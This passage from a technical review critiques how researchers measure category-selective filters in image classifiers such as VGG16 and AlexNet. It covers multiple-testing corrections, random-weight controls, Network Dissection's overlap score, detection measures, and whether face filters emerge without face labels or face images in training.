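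Malakhova chooses a class and looks for filters selective for it, whereas INVERT starts with a filter and looks for the label that fits it best. The labels can be ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 473 broader categories such as "truck", or combinations of these. For one neuron, Bykov and colleagues compared a deliberately poor label, which had a p-value of 0.35, with the labels INVERT found, which all had p-values below 0.005. They also tested INVERT on the output nodes of three ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known. It chose the correct label for 73 to 87 per cent of the nodes, while Network Dissection did so for about 19 per cent.

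However, the p-value alone doesn't account for the number of labels tested. With 1,473 single labels, a neuron with no preference would get a p-value below 0.005 for about seven of them. And with 50,000 test images, even very weak preferences become significant. For a category with 500 images, an AUC of 0.53 is enough to be significant at the 0.05 level, although the neuron would respond less strongly to an image from the category than to one from outside it in 47 per cent of pairs.

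A significant label can also be wrong. INVERT gave the label "African chameleon" to a neuron in ResNet18, another ImageNet network. When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the test set, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

### Testing thousands of filters

Testing all of VGG16's convolutional filters for four classes takes 16,896 tests. At a significance level of 0.05, about 845 of them would come out positive even if no filter had any preference.

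Brain imaging has a famous example of failing to correct for the number of tests. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Their uncorrected analysis found places in the salmon where the signal was related to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a BERT language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, at p < 0.05 without correction.

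The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For VGG16 it gives 0.05/16,896, or about three in a million. A permutation test needs about 338,000 shuffles to reach a p-value that low, because its lowest possible p-value is 1/(number of shuffles + 1).

Applying each shuffle to all the filters at once takes less computation, because a few thousand shuffles are enough. For each shuffle, the test calculates how many standard deviations each filter's shuffled share lies above chance and records only the highest value in the network. A filter passes if its real score, measured the same way, exceeds the highest value from 95 per cent of the shuffles. This method also accounts for filters that respond alike, whereas Bonferroni treats them as unrelated.

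Both corrections limit the probability of even one false positive. Someone who wants a list of promising filters may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives in the list. At a rate of 5 per cent, a list of 200 filters would contain about ten false positives. Lado and Dobs corrected their t-tests this way.

A test that measures what each filter adds to the others can miss two filters that respond almost identically to faces, because neither adds much to the other. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) proposes testing clusters of units first and dividing a cluster only where the data can separate its members. In simulations, this method found clusters that Bonferroni-corrected tests of single units missed, while controlling the false-positive rate.

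### Separate images for choosing and measuring

The filters with the highest scores owe some of their score to chance. With 75 images in each of four classes and a standard deviation of 0.025 in the face share, the highest-scoring of 4,224 filters with no preference would have a face share of about 0.34. On new photographs, the same filter would average 0.25. Correcting for multiple tests makes such a filter less likely to pass, but the scores of the filters that do pass are still too high on average.

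The solution is to choose filters with one set of images and measure them with another. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) does this for labels attached to individual neurons, using pictures from a Google Images search for each proposed label. It uses 80 per cent of the pictures to check whether the neuron responds and keeps 20 per cent for a Mann–Whitney test. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), which used the same kind of evaluation, 32 of 64 neurons responded to at least 80 per cent of the new pictures for their label. Three of the 32 then failed the significance test, since a neuron that responds to most pictures of pillows may respond just as strongly to pictures of other things.

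When there are no images to spare, a mathematical bound can limit how far a label's score on the test images may be from its true score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives such a bound for the worst case over all the labels searched.

### A control network with random weights

Shuffling the labels tests whether a filter's responses are related to them. It can't show that training produced the relation, because photographs of faces and cars differ in colour and contrast, and even a random filter responds to those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, because some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than in the random copy. The paper considers even this comparison a weak test, since several incompatible explanations can fit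 the same network equally well.

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) used an untrained network as a control to re-examine a claim that a network trained on ImageNet had developed a sense of number. The original study showed the trained network 336 pictures of dots and found that 9.6 per cent of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer were selective for the number of dots. Zhang and Wu found 12.8 per cent in the random-weight network.

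They also increased the number of pictures from the original seven for each combination of number and display style. With 20, about 2 per cent of the trained network's units passed, and with 80, none did. Zhang and Wu attribute the original result to having too few pictures compared with the number of units, but this can't be the whole explanation. The significance level was 0.01, so about 1 per cent of non-selective units should pass however many pictures there are.

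The rest of the criterion probably matters more. A unit also had to show no significant response to the style of the display, such as the size and spacing of the dots. With few pictures, the test can easily miss such a response and pass a unit that would fail with more pictures. A face test that required no significant response to dogs would have the same flaw, accepting more filters as the test set shrank. It is safer to require a significantly stronger response to faces than to dogs.

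### A recent test with held-out images

Lu and Wang (2025) use that kind of comparison in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*. They tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, with 144 images each of faces, bodies, places and words, plus 144 scrambled images as a control for simple visual features. They randomly split each class into two halves of 72 and used the first half to find selective units. A unit counted as face-selective, for example, if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other four classes in separate t-tests (p < 0.05). They used the second half to confirm the preferences and measure their strength with the mean-difference index.

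They also tested a copy of the network that had been trained further to label each image and produce a numerical summary of its caption, written by another model. The copy and the original both classified 76.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The table gives the percentage of selective units in the last convolutional layer, where "unit" means a single position in an activation map.

| Class | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with caption training |
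|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01 | 7.01 |
| Bodies | 1.27 | 5.34 |
| Words | 1.23 | 6.32 |
| Places | 0.80 | 3.09 |

This layer has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 units, so 2.01 per cent is about 2,000 of them. Lu and Wang mention no correction for testing so many units, but their criterion requires a unit to pass four comparisons, which makes it much stricter than a single test at 0.05. If a unit has no preference and its responses follow a bell curve, its probability of counting as face-selective is at most about 0.3 per cent. Chance would then account for at most about 300 of the 2,000.

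Units that respond equally to faces and bodies, and little to anything else, are harder to exclude. They easily pass three of the comparisons and have up to a 5 per cent chance of passing the fourth. If the layer has many such units, some will be wrongly counted as face-selective. The held-out images help detect these errors, because units that passed by luck will on average show no preference for faces over bodies in new images.

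An earlier version of the study used 40 images per class, two kinds of scrambled picture, and the same images for choosing units and measuring them. It found that 2.20 per cent of ResNet-50's units were selective for faces, 1.80 for bodies, 1.34 for words and 0.81 for scenes. With nearly twice as many images per class in the selection step, all of these figures except the one for bodies barely changed. By contrast, the number-selective units largely disappeared when Zhang and Wu roughly tripled the number of images.

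Caption training more than tripled the proportion of selective units for every class, but those units were less selective on average, with a lower mean-difference index. The unmodified ResNet-50 had no matching period of extra training, so some of the change may come from longer training rather than the captions. Either way, the percentage of units that pass a significance test can rise while their average selectivity falls, so it doesn't measure how strongly those units prefer a class.

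## Selective filters and object detectors

Malakhova uses "detector" and "category-selective filter" interchangeably for a filter whose activation share passes her threshold. In the stricter sense, a face detector should let somebody judge from its response to a new photograph whether it contains a face. Activation share can't establish that a filter meets this standard, because it compares total responses to whole classes and involves no decision about any single image.

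### Measures of detection

To use a filter as a detector, somebody has to choose a threshold and count every image with a response above it as a positive. For a face filter, a face above the threshold is a hit and a face below it is a miss. Any other image above the threshold is a false alarm. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the proportion of all the faces that are hits.
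- Precision is the proportion of the images above the threshold that are faces. Precision among the top images uses whatever threshold lets a fixed number of images through, such as 60.
- The false-alarm rate is the proportion of all the other images that are above the threshold.
- The false-alarm proportion is the proportion of the images above the threshold that aren't faces, or 1 minus precision.
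- Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 if faces and other images pass the threshold equally often. Maximum informedness is the highest value at any threshold.

The d′ measure, which relates the gap between two average responses to their spread, needs no threshold.

Two hypothetical filters show how far these measures can disagree. The test set has 10 faces and 90 non-face images. The narrow filter outputs 10 for three of the faces and 0 for everything else. The broad filter outputs 6 for all ten faces, 8 for nine of the non-face images, and 0 for the remaining 81. The threshold is 5, which maximizes informedness for both filters.

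| Measure | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Activation share, from class averages | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Mean-difference index | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Precision among the top three images | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| False-alarm proportion | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Informedness | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| d′ | 0.93 | 3.06 |

The narrow filter scores higher on activation share, the index and precision, even though it misses seven of the ten faces. The broad filter scores higher on recall, informedness and d′ because it finds every face, although nearly half of the images it responds to show something else. Misses don't lower the narrow filter's activation share, which would be 1 whether the filter responded to one face, three or all ten.

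The false-alarm proportion also depends on how rare the class is. Suppose the test set has 9,990 other images instead of 90, and the broad filter still responds to a tenth of them. It produces 999 false alarms along with its ten hits, so 99 per cent of the images above the threshold aren't faces. Its recall, false-alarm rate and informedness stay the same.

### The overlap score of Network Dissection

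Network Dissection compares regions within images rather than whole images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, use a collection called Broden, in which most of the photographs have labels for individual pixels. The labels cover more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the filter's response exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
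2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark every pixel where the response exceeds the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The counts run over the whole collection. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Give the filter the label with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

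An IoU of 1 means the marked and labelled regions are identical, so 0.04 sounds very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique of the idea that single units stand for concepts, calls the criterion "surprisingly low" and objects that even the best examples reach only about 0.30.

Part of the reason is that the marked pixels make up only about 0.5 per cent of the total, which makes the criterion much harder to meet for large concepts than for small ones. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel lies on it, and a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent can't reach 0.04. To reach 0.04, a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels needs about 42 per cent of the marked pixels to lie on it, whereas one that covers 0.5 per cent needs only 8 per cent, which is still 16 times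 the overlap expected by chance.

Bau and colleagues defend the criterion as a way to compare networks. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. They also replaced the 256 filters in one layer with random mixtures of those filters that kept all the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so the original filters matched concepts far better than the mixtures did. This is good evidence that the labels describe something real about the filters, but a filter can match a concept much better than a random mixture and still be a poor detector.

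A check with human raters has a similar limit. The raters saw 15 images with the patches that activated a filter most strongly and judged whether the filter's label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. Bau and colleagues counted only the 194 of 256 filters that people had already found interpretable. Because the raters saw only the strongest responses, their answers concern precision, and a filter that failed to respond to most lamps could still be accepted as a lamp filter.

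The labels also depend on the threshold in step 1, so the same filter can look like a detector of something specific or something vague. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, a looser threshold tends to match filters with general concepts such as colours and textures, while a tighter one finds fewer objects.

### Butterfly units in AlexNet

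Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures to the same units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They mainly studied AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. This favours the units, since their scores exclude photographs that the network misclassified. They examined 233 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 nodes in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the second (fc7).

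Two common measures suggested strong selectivity. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, about two thirds of those examined, had a mean-difference index above 0.9. Precision here was the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that came from the most common class among them. An earlier study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had asked people to interpret each unit's 60 most activating images and called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.

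The units appeared much less selective on the stricter measures. No unit responded more strongly to every image of one class than to all other images, although some units had done so in small recurrent networks that some of the same researchers had studied. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's images that activated a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The highest share was 8 per cent, for an fc7 unit that responds most strongly to monarch butterflies, even though this unit had a precision of 0.97 and an index of 0.90.

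Their main example is another butterfly unit, number 1,199 in fc6. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 are monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Its index is 0.92, which converts to an activation share of 0.89 in a test with four equal classes and a minimum response of zero. It would look like an excellent butterfly filter on Malakhova's measure.

The images included 1,241 monarch butterflies, so a threshold that passes only the 60 images with the strongest responses finds 5 per cent of them. The other butterflies are spread over the whole range of responses, and 72 get no response. The selectivity index is high, at 0.92, because most other images get no response either. With an average response of 39 to butterflies, that index implies an average of only about 1.6 to everything else.

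Lowering the threshold finds more butterflies but also lets in many other images. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above the corresponding threshold aren't monarch butterflies. They call this the false-alarm rate, but it is the false-alarm proportion defined above. Their own counts imply a slightly lower proportion. The 72 butterflies with no response limit recall to 0.94, so with an informedness of 0.82 the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.12. At that limit there would be roughly 1,170 hits and 88,000 false alarms, a false-alarm proportion of 98.7 per cent.

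The 88,000 false alarms reflect the test set as much as the unit, because only one image in 581 is a monarch butterfly. In a set with equal numbers of butterflies and other images, the same threshold would give a false-alarm proportion of about 11 per cent. Maximising informedness also tends to give a low threshold when the class is rare, because it weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of the false-alarm rate equally, even though here the first is 12 butterflies and the second is about 7,200 other images. A false-alarm proportion of 99 per cent is therefore weaker evidence against the unit than it appears. The poor recall at high thresholds is stronger evidence, since a good detector should find more than 5 per cent of butterflies before the false alarms accumulate.

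Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belonged to the classes school bus, trolleybus and minibus. For each network, they took a unit with the highest or joint-highest overlap score for buses and measured its precision among the 100 images that activated it most strongly.

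| Network | Training labels | Overlap score (IoU) | Precision | Mean-difference index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet objects | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| VGG16 | Scenes | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The first unit responded to buses with an average activation of 72.5, compared with 22.8 for other images, yet none of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to a bus class. Across all 49 bus detectors in the three networks, the highest precision was 0.58. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background can count as a false alarm. This could explain some of the low figures, though probably not the first unit's precision of zero.

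### Generated images of the same units

Malakhova illustrated her selected filters with images from a generator called PPGN. Gale and colleagues used the same generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units. They showed each set to five or six people and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was. Training examples showed participants that a shared colour, shape or texture didn't count.

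At least 80 per cent of viewers saw the same object for 4.3 per cent of the conv5 filters and 3.1 per cent of the fc6 nodes. The figure was 59.3 per cent for the output nodes, each of which has an ImageNet label. So the method can produce recognisable objects when a unit represents one, although it failed for about two fifths of the output nodes.

When people agreed on an object in the hidden layers, it usually wasn't the class that the other measures favoured. In conv5, it matched the class of the unit's single strongest photograph 34 per cent of the time and never matched the class with the highest index. For example, one set of images looked like dogs to everyone who saw it, and the unit's strongest photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". One would therefore expect images from hidden layers to look corrupted, as Malakhova's do, and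 a recognisable image wouldn't have confirmed that the filter detected its class.

### How good a detector has to be

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but they concede that the standard is "a terminological point". A strict standard would require perfect separation between the class and everything else. They consider a more moderate standard reasonable, which would require a threshold with more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

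Even the moderate standard is hard to meet when the class is rare. For monarch butterflies, a unit needs at least 621 hits, and fewer false alarms than hits among more than 720,000 other images. A unit that responded to every butterfly would still fail if it also responded to 0.2 per cent of the other images. None of the published measures tests this standard directly. Recall at 95 per cent precision is stricter, and maximum informedness selects thresholds at which at least 96 per cent of the images that activate the unit are false alarms, even for the best unit. Some units could conceivably pass at a threshold between these two.

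*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published the same year by the Network Dissection group, still uses the term "object detector" but adds a test on whole images to the overlap score. Filter 150 in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG16 has an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes. The researchers used a threshold on its strongest response to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998. The average of its recall and its accuracy on the other images was 85.6 per cent, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. This is a strong result for a single filter tested on photographs from a different collection.

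This answers the complaint that an IoU below 0.1 shows a negligible match, but not the complaint about false alarms. Only two in a thousand ImageNet classes are airplanes, so if the filter was equally accurate on airplanes and on other images, about 99 per cent of the photographs above its threshold would show no airplane. The two groups agree about the filter's responses but can disagree about whether to call it a detector, because one requires good separation between airplanes and other images and the other requires that most alarms be correct. For Malakhova's purpose, choosing features for a later classifier, good separation is probably the more relevant standard, because the classifier can combine many imperfect filters.

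### Four measures of face selectivity

Lado and Dobs tested whether different measures agree about which filters prefer faces. They chose a VGG16 trained on both faces and objects because earlier work had found a distinct set of filters in it that mattered for faces but not for objects. That makes it a better place to look for face filters than Malakhova's network. The images came from a functional localizer made for brain scans.

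Besides the mean-difference index, with its cut-off of 0.3, they used three other criteria:

- a d′ above 0.65;
- a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the responses, with p < 0.001;
- t-tests of faces against each other category separately, all significant at 0.05 after correction.

The d′ criterion is lenient for a detector. If the responses to faces and to other images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a filter with a d′ of 0.65 has a maximum informedness of about 0.25. At the best threshold, it classifies 63 per cent of the faces and 37 per cent of the other images as faces.

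The measures gave very different counts, and only the index showed a clear increase in selectivity towards the deeper layers. A researcher looking for the layer with the most face-selective filters could therefore get a different answer by changing the measure, and Malakhova's plot of selective filters by layer uses only one measure.

Lado and Dobs also compared each measure's ranking of the filters in the last convolutional layer with an ablation ranking, based on how much damage silencing each filter did. The index came closest to the ablation ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The correlation is presumably negative because the most important filter has rank 1, so higher selectivity goes with a lower rank number. It accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ranks. The other three measures ranked the filters similarly to one another, but differently from both the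 index and ablation.

Yet the four measures seemed to select equally informative filters. For each measure, Lado and Dobs took 96 of the filters it selected in the last convolutional layer and trained a linear classifier on their responses to tell 100 people apart, with ten photographs of each. Accuracy was very similar for all four.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four sets may be equally useful for recognising people without being equally good at finding faces. They mention no comparison with 96 filters picked at random, and most filters in the layer may hold information about identity. Recognising people is also a different task from detecting faces. A perfect face detector that responded identically to every face would not help to tell people apart, while a filter for beards could help a good deal.

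The measures agreed more in deeper layers, but only in a trained network. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, they agreed more in the trained network than in the same network before training. The choice of measure therefore matters most in the early layers, where Malakhova reported many filters selective for cars and face-like objects.

### Testing the measures with wrong labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two tests of the measures used to score how well a label describes a neuron. Both start with a neuron and a label that describes it well, then make the label worse and check whether the score falls. The Missing Labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it. The Extra Labels test adds it to random images that shouldn't have it, until twice as many images have it.

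Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is 1 for the label "pet", but also for "animal", because every image that excites the neuron shows an animal. Recall is 1 for "pet", but also for "dog" and "cat", because the neuron responds to every dog and every cat. The overlap score is 1 only for "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's response. The names here keep their earlier meanings.)

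Eighteen measures were tried on vision and language models. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure needed more than 90 per cent on both tests and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

| Measure | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails |
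| Informedness, as balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 99.5 | Fails |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails |
| Difference between average responses | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails |
| Overlap score (IoU) | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |

Only cosine similarity, the F1 score (which always ranks labels in the same order as the overlap score) and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Informedness, which Gale and colleagues prefer to precision, fails the Missing Labels test because of rare classes. If only one image in a thousand shows a face, removing the label from half the faces adds few strong responses to the large group of images without the label. The false-alarm rate and the recall among faces that keep their label barely change.

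Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test activation share, but its results on their tests follow from its formula. The total response stays fixed when the labels change, so removing half the face labels cuts the face share roughly in half, and the share passes the Missing Labels test. It fails the Extra Labels test because no response is negative after the minimum has been subtracted, so adding labels can't lower the sum for the class. In the earlier example with eight images, faces had a share of 14/27, or 0.52. Treating the two dogs as faces would raise it to 20/27, or 0.74, and labelling all eight images as faces would raise it to 1.

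The version based on class averages does the reverse when the class is rare. It passes the Extra Labels test because extra labels bring weak responses into the class and lower its average. But if one image in a thousand shows a face, and the average response is 7 for faces and 2.17 for everything else, removing half the face labels lowers the score by only 0.0002, too little to pass.

Neither failure matters much when Malakhova's test ranks filters for one fixed class, because the test scores every filter against the same labels. The failures matter when someone uses the score to say what a filter responds to. With the original formula, "faces or dogs" can never score lower than "faces", so a high score can't show that the narrower description is correct.

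The correlation between a filter's responses and image labels (1 for faces, 0 for other images) would be easy to use instead of activation share, since it needs the same data. It also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels for neurons with known functions, mostly output neurons. But it too depends on how common the class is. In the set of 100 images, the narrow and broad filters have correlations of 0.53 and 0.57. With 9,990 other images instead of 90, the narrow filter's correlation is 0.55 and the broad filter's is 0.07, because the broad filter's 999 false alarms now far outnumber its few hits.

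## What it means that a class was never trained on

Malakhova tested VGG16 for face filters because ImageNet has no label for faces. People often call such a class "untrained" or "unseen". Those words can describe three different conditions, and the explanation for a face filter depends on which one holds.

- No label: the training images contain faces, but the network never has to name one. A face filter may have developed because faces helped the network to choose among the labels it does have.
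- No images: the training images contain no faces. The filter's weights must then come from other things in the pictures, such as the heads of dogs, or from the random values they had before training.
- No training: every weight is still a random number. A filter can then prefer faces only because of the network's design and the differences between the test images.

### People and faces in ImageNet

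Three of ImageNet's 1,000 labels name people. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) lists them as scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Malakhova's statement that in ImageNet "there is no category for the human person, face, or body" is therefore true only of general categories. The official list of labels, ImageNet's *browse synsets*, also includes 20 kinds of monkey, ape and lemur, and things people wear on their heads, such as sunglasses, ski masks and football helmets.

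ImageNet images contain far more people than their labels suggest. Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 1,431,093 of the images and paid crowd workers to correct the results. They counted 562,626 faces, which appeared in 17 per cent of the images (243,198). The count is probably fairly accurate. On 20 labels chosen because the detector was likely to do badly on them, the corrected annotations had an average of 1.25 false faces and 0.95 missed faces per 50 images. In 50 pictures of gorillas, the detector marked 32 human faces that weren't there, and seven remained after correction.

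A class that has no label can still appear in the training images. *Beyond saliency* (2017) compares VGG16 with VGG-Face, a network of the same design trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces, and states that VGG16 had "no exposure to human faces". Given a photograph of a girl holding a puppy, VGG-Face relied on the girl's face and VGG16 on the dog. But if 17 per cent of VGG16's training images contained faces, it was trained on more than 200,000 pictures with faces in them. A more likely reason for the difference is that VGG16 has a label for Labrador retrievers and none for girls.

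Faces are also spread very unevenly across the labels, as Yang and colleagues' counts show.

| Label or group of labels | Images with at least one face (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Bridegroom | 97.5 |
| Clothing (49 labels) | 58.9 |
| Musical instruments (26 labels) | 47.6 |
| Wheeled vehicles (44 labels) | 35.3 |
| All 1,000 labels | 17 |
| Insects (27 labels) | 1.8 |
| Birds (59 labels) | 1.7 |
| Rock beauty (a fish) | 0.1 |

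A face is 28 times as common in a picture of a musical instrument as in a picture of a bird. Training adjusts the weights to reduce labelling errors, so a filter can come to respond to faces because they help to distinguish musical instruments from birds. Faces help only a little on average, though. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested several networks on images with a grey patch over every face, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

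Malakhova found more dog filters than face filters. ImageNet has roughly 120 dog labels, which at the average of 1,431 images per label comes to about 170,000 pictures, fewer than the 243,198 pictures with faces. If dog filters really are more common, the number of pictures can't be the reason. The labels probably are, though size could also be a reason, because a dog usually fills much of its picture while many of the faces belong to bystanders.

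A network may not need labels to develop class-selective filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes a VGG16 trained without human labels. The method sorts images into clusters by the network's responses, trains the network to predict each image's cluster, and repeats. Images generated for filters in the last convolutional layer suggested that some responded to faces, eyes, fingers or groups of people. The researchers picked these filters by hand and judged them from generated images, so this is much weaker evidence than a score on labelled photographs. But it suggests that training on unlabelled pictures of people can be enough to produce such filters.

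### Unlabelled objects and parts

Networks can also develop filters for unlabelled things other than faces. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network only to name kinds of scene and found units that responded to particular objects. They explain that scenes are composed of objects, so a network that learns to recognise scenes also learns the objects in them. A bed, for instance, is good evidence of a bedroom. Because they judged each unit only by the images that activated it most strongly, the result shows a preference for unlabelled objects but doesn't establish that the units detect them reliably.

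Networks form class-selective filters much more readily for some classes than for others. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) examined filters in the fifth convolutional layer of a network before and after fine-tuning. It reports nearly class-specific filters for people, bicycles, cars and cats. A linear classifier needed only a few filters to recognise people or bicycles, but substantially more for most other classes.

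Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, looked for filters that respond to parts of objects, such as wheels, heads and tails. Their main network was an AlexNet pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to find the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a benchmark that has no labels for parts. They tested 105 parts as follows:

1. Crop each image to the object that has the part, so that the test for cows' heads uses only pictures of cows.
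2. Treat every local peak in a filter's activation map as a guess at where the part is.
3. Adjust the position and size of the guessed box with a formula fitted to that filter and that part.
4. Search for the combination of filters in a layer with the highest average precision, which both false alarms and misses lower.

A part counted as having emerged if the best combination of filters in the last convolutional layer detected it with an average precision above 30 per cent. By this criterion, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. By a looser criterion, which required a combination to find more than half of a part's examples and ignored false alarms, 71 emerged. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call 34 a modest number, given how much help they gave the filters.

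Even 34 may be too high, because the help alone can produce a good score for a large part. The table gives the average precision of the best single filter in two layers.

| Part | First layer | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle: body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Horse: torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| Bicycle: wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| Person: head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| Person: hair | 3.9 | 30.6 |
| Cat: eye | 0.6 | 4.3 |

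Filters in AlexNet's first layer cover 11 × 11 pixels and respond to edges and colours, so a precision of 73.0 can't mean that one of them recognises bottles. The body of a bottle fills most of a picture cropped to the bottle, so a box of about the right size in the middle will usually be correct. The person's head is better evidence of learning, because its score rises from 6.6 to 58.2 and no combination of filters in the last layer did better than the best one alone. The head is also the part most like a face. But the filter only had to find heads in pictures of people, without telling them apart from anything else, and PASCAL VOC, unlike ImageNet, has a general label for people.

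The same test on other versions of AlexNet shows how much the training labels matter. Averaged over all the parts, the best combinations in the last convolutional layer scored 24.2 in the fine-tuned network, 23.2 in a network trained only on ImageNet's labels, and 18.1 in one trained to name 205 kinds of scene. Parts matter less in training for scenes, since a stretch of water or sky can be enough to identify a beach. The comparison included no network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the 18.1 comes from training.

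Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also ran a test that needed no list of parts. For each object class, people looked at the ten images that activated each filter most, with the active regions highlighted, and said whether the regions showed the same thing. On average, 7 per cent of the filters corresponded to a part of the object. About 10 per cent corresponded to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts, and most corresponded to nothing consistent. But of the roughly nine filters that contributed most to identifying a class, 40 per cent corresponded to parts. Filters also emerged much more often for parts that help to distinguish an object from others than for parts that don't. Both results fit the idea that training produces filters for an unlabelled thing when detecting it helps the network predict the labels.

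### Training without pictures of faces

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with the faces removed. They screened the images with a face detector, and then two people judged each image separately. They discarded an image if either person saw a human or other primate face in it, even a partial one and at any angle, or a cartoon, artwork or object with human features. They also dropped every label left with fewer than 640 images, about half the original number.

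They lost 264 labels this way. Yang and colleagues found only 106 labels where more than half of the images contained human faces, so the screening seems to have been very cautious. It probably left few human faces in the training set, but it also removed nearly half of the images.

To find face-selective filters, Xu and colleagues used photographs of faces and of 204 kinds of object, with 80 images in each category. They averaged each activation map in the last convolutional layer instead of taking its maximum. A filter counted as face-selective if its average response was highest for faces and significantly higher than for the next category, after a Bonferroni correction. This test is stricter than comparing faces with the average of all the objects, because a single kind of object can disqualify a filter. They used an ordinary pre-trained AlexNet for comparison.

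| | Faces removed | Ordinary AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 662,619 | 1,281,167 |
| Labels | 736 | 1,000 |
| Face-selective filters, out of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Average response to faces, divided by response to the second-highest category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Face photographs recognised as faces (per cent) | 86.5 | 93.9 |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart (per cent) | 69.3 | 65.9 |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | No | Yes |

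The two accuracy figures come from new classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained on the responses of the last convolutional layer. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two face-selective filters, again less selective than those in the ordinary AlexNet, so the result wasn't specific to one training run.

The surviving preference was slight. In a test with four equal classes and a minimum response of zero, a filter that responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to each other class would have an activation share of 0.30, not far above chance, which is 0.25. A ratio of 3.63 would give a share of 0.55. Training on pictures of faces therefore seems to matter much more for the strength of the preference than for its existence.

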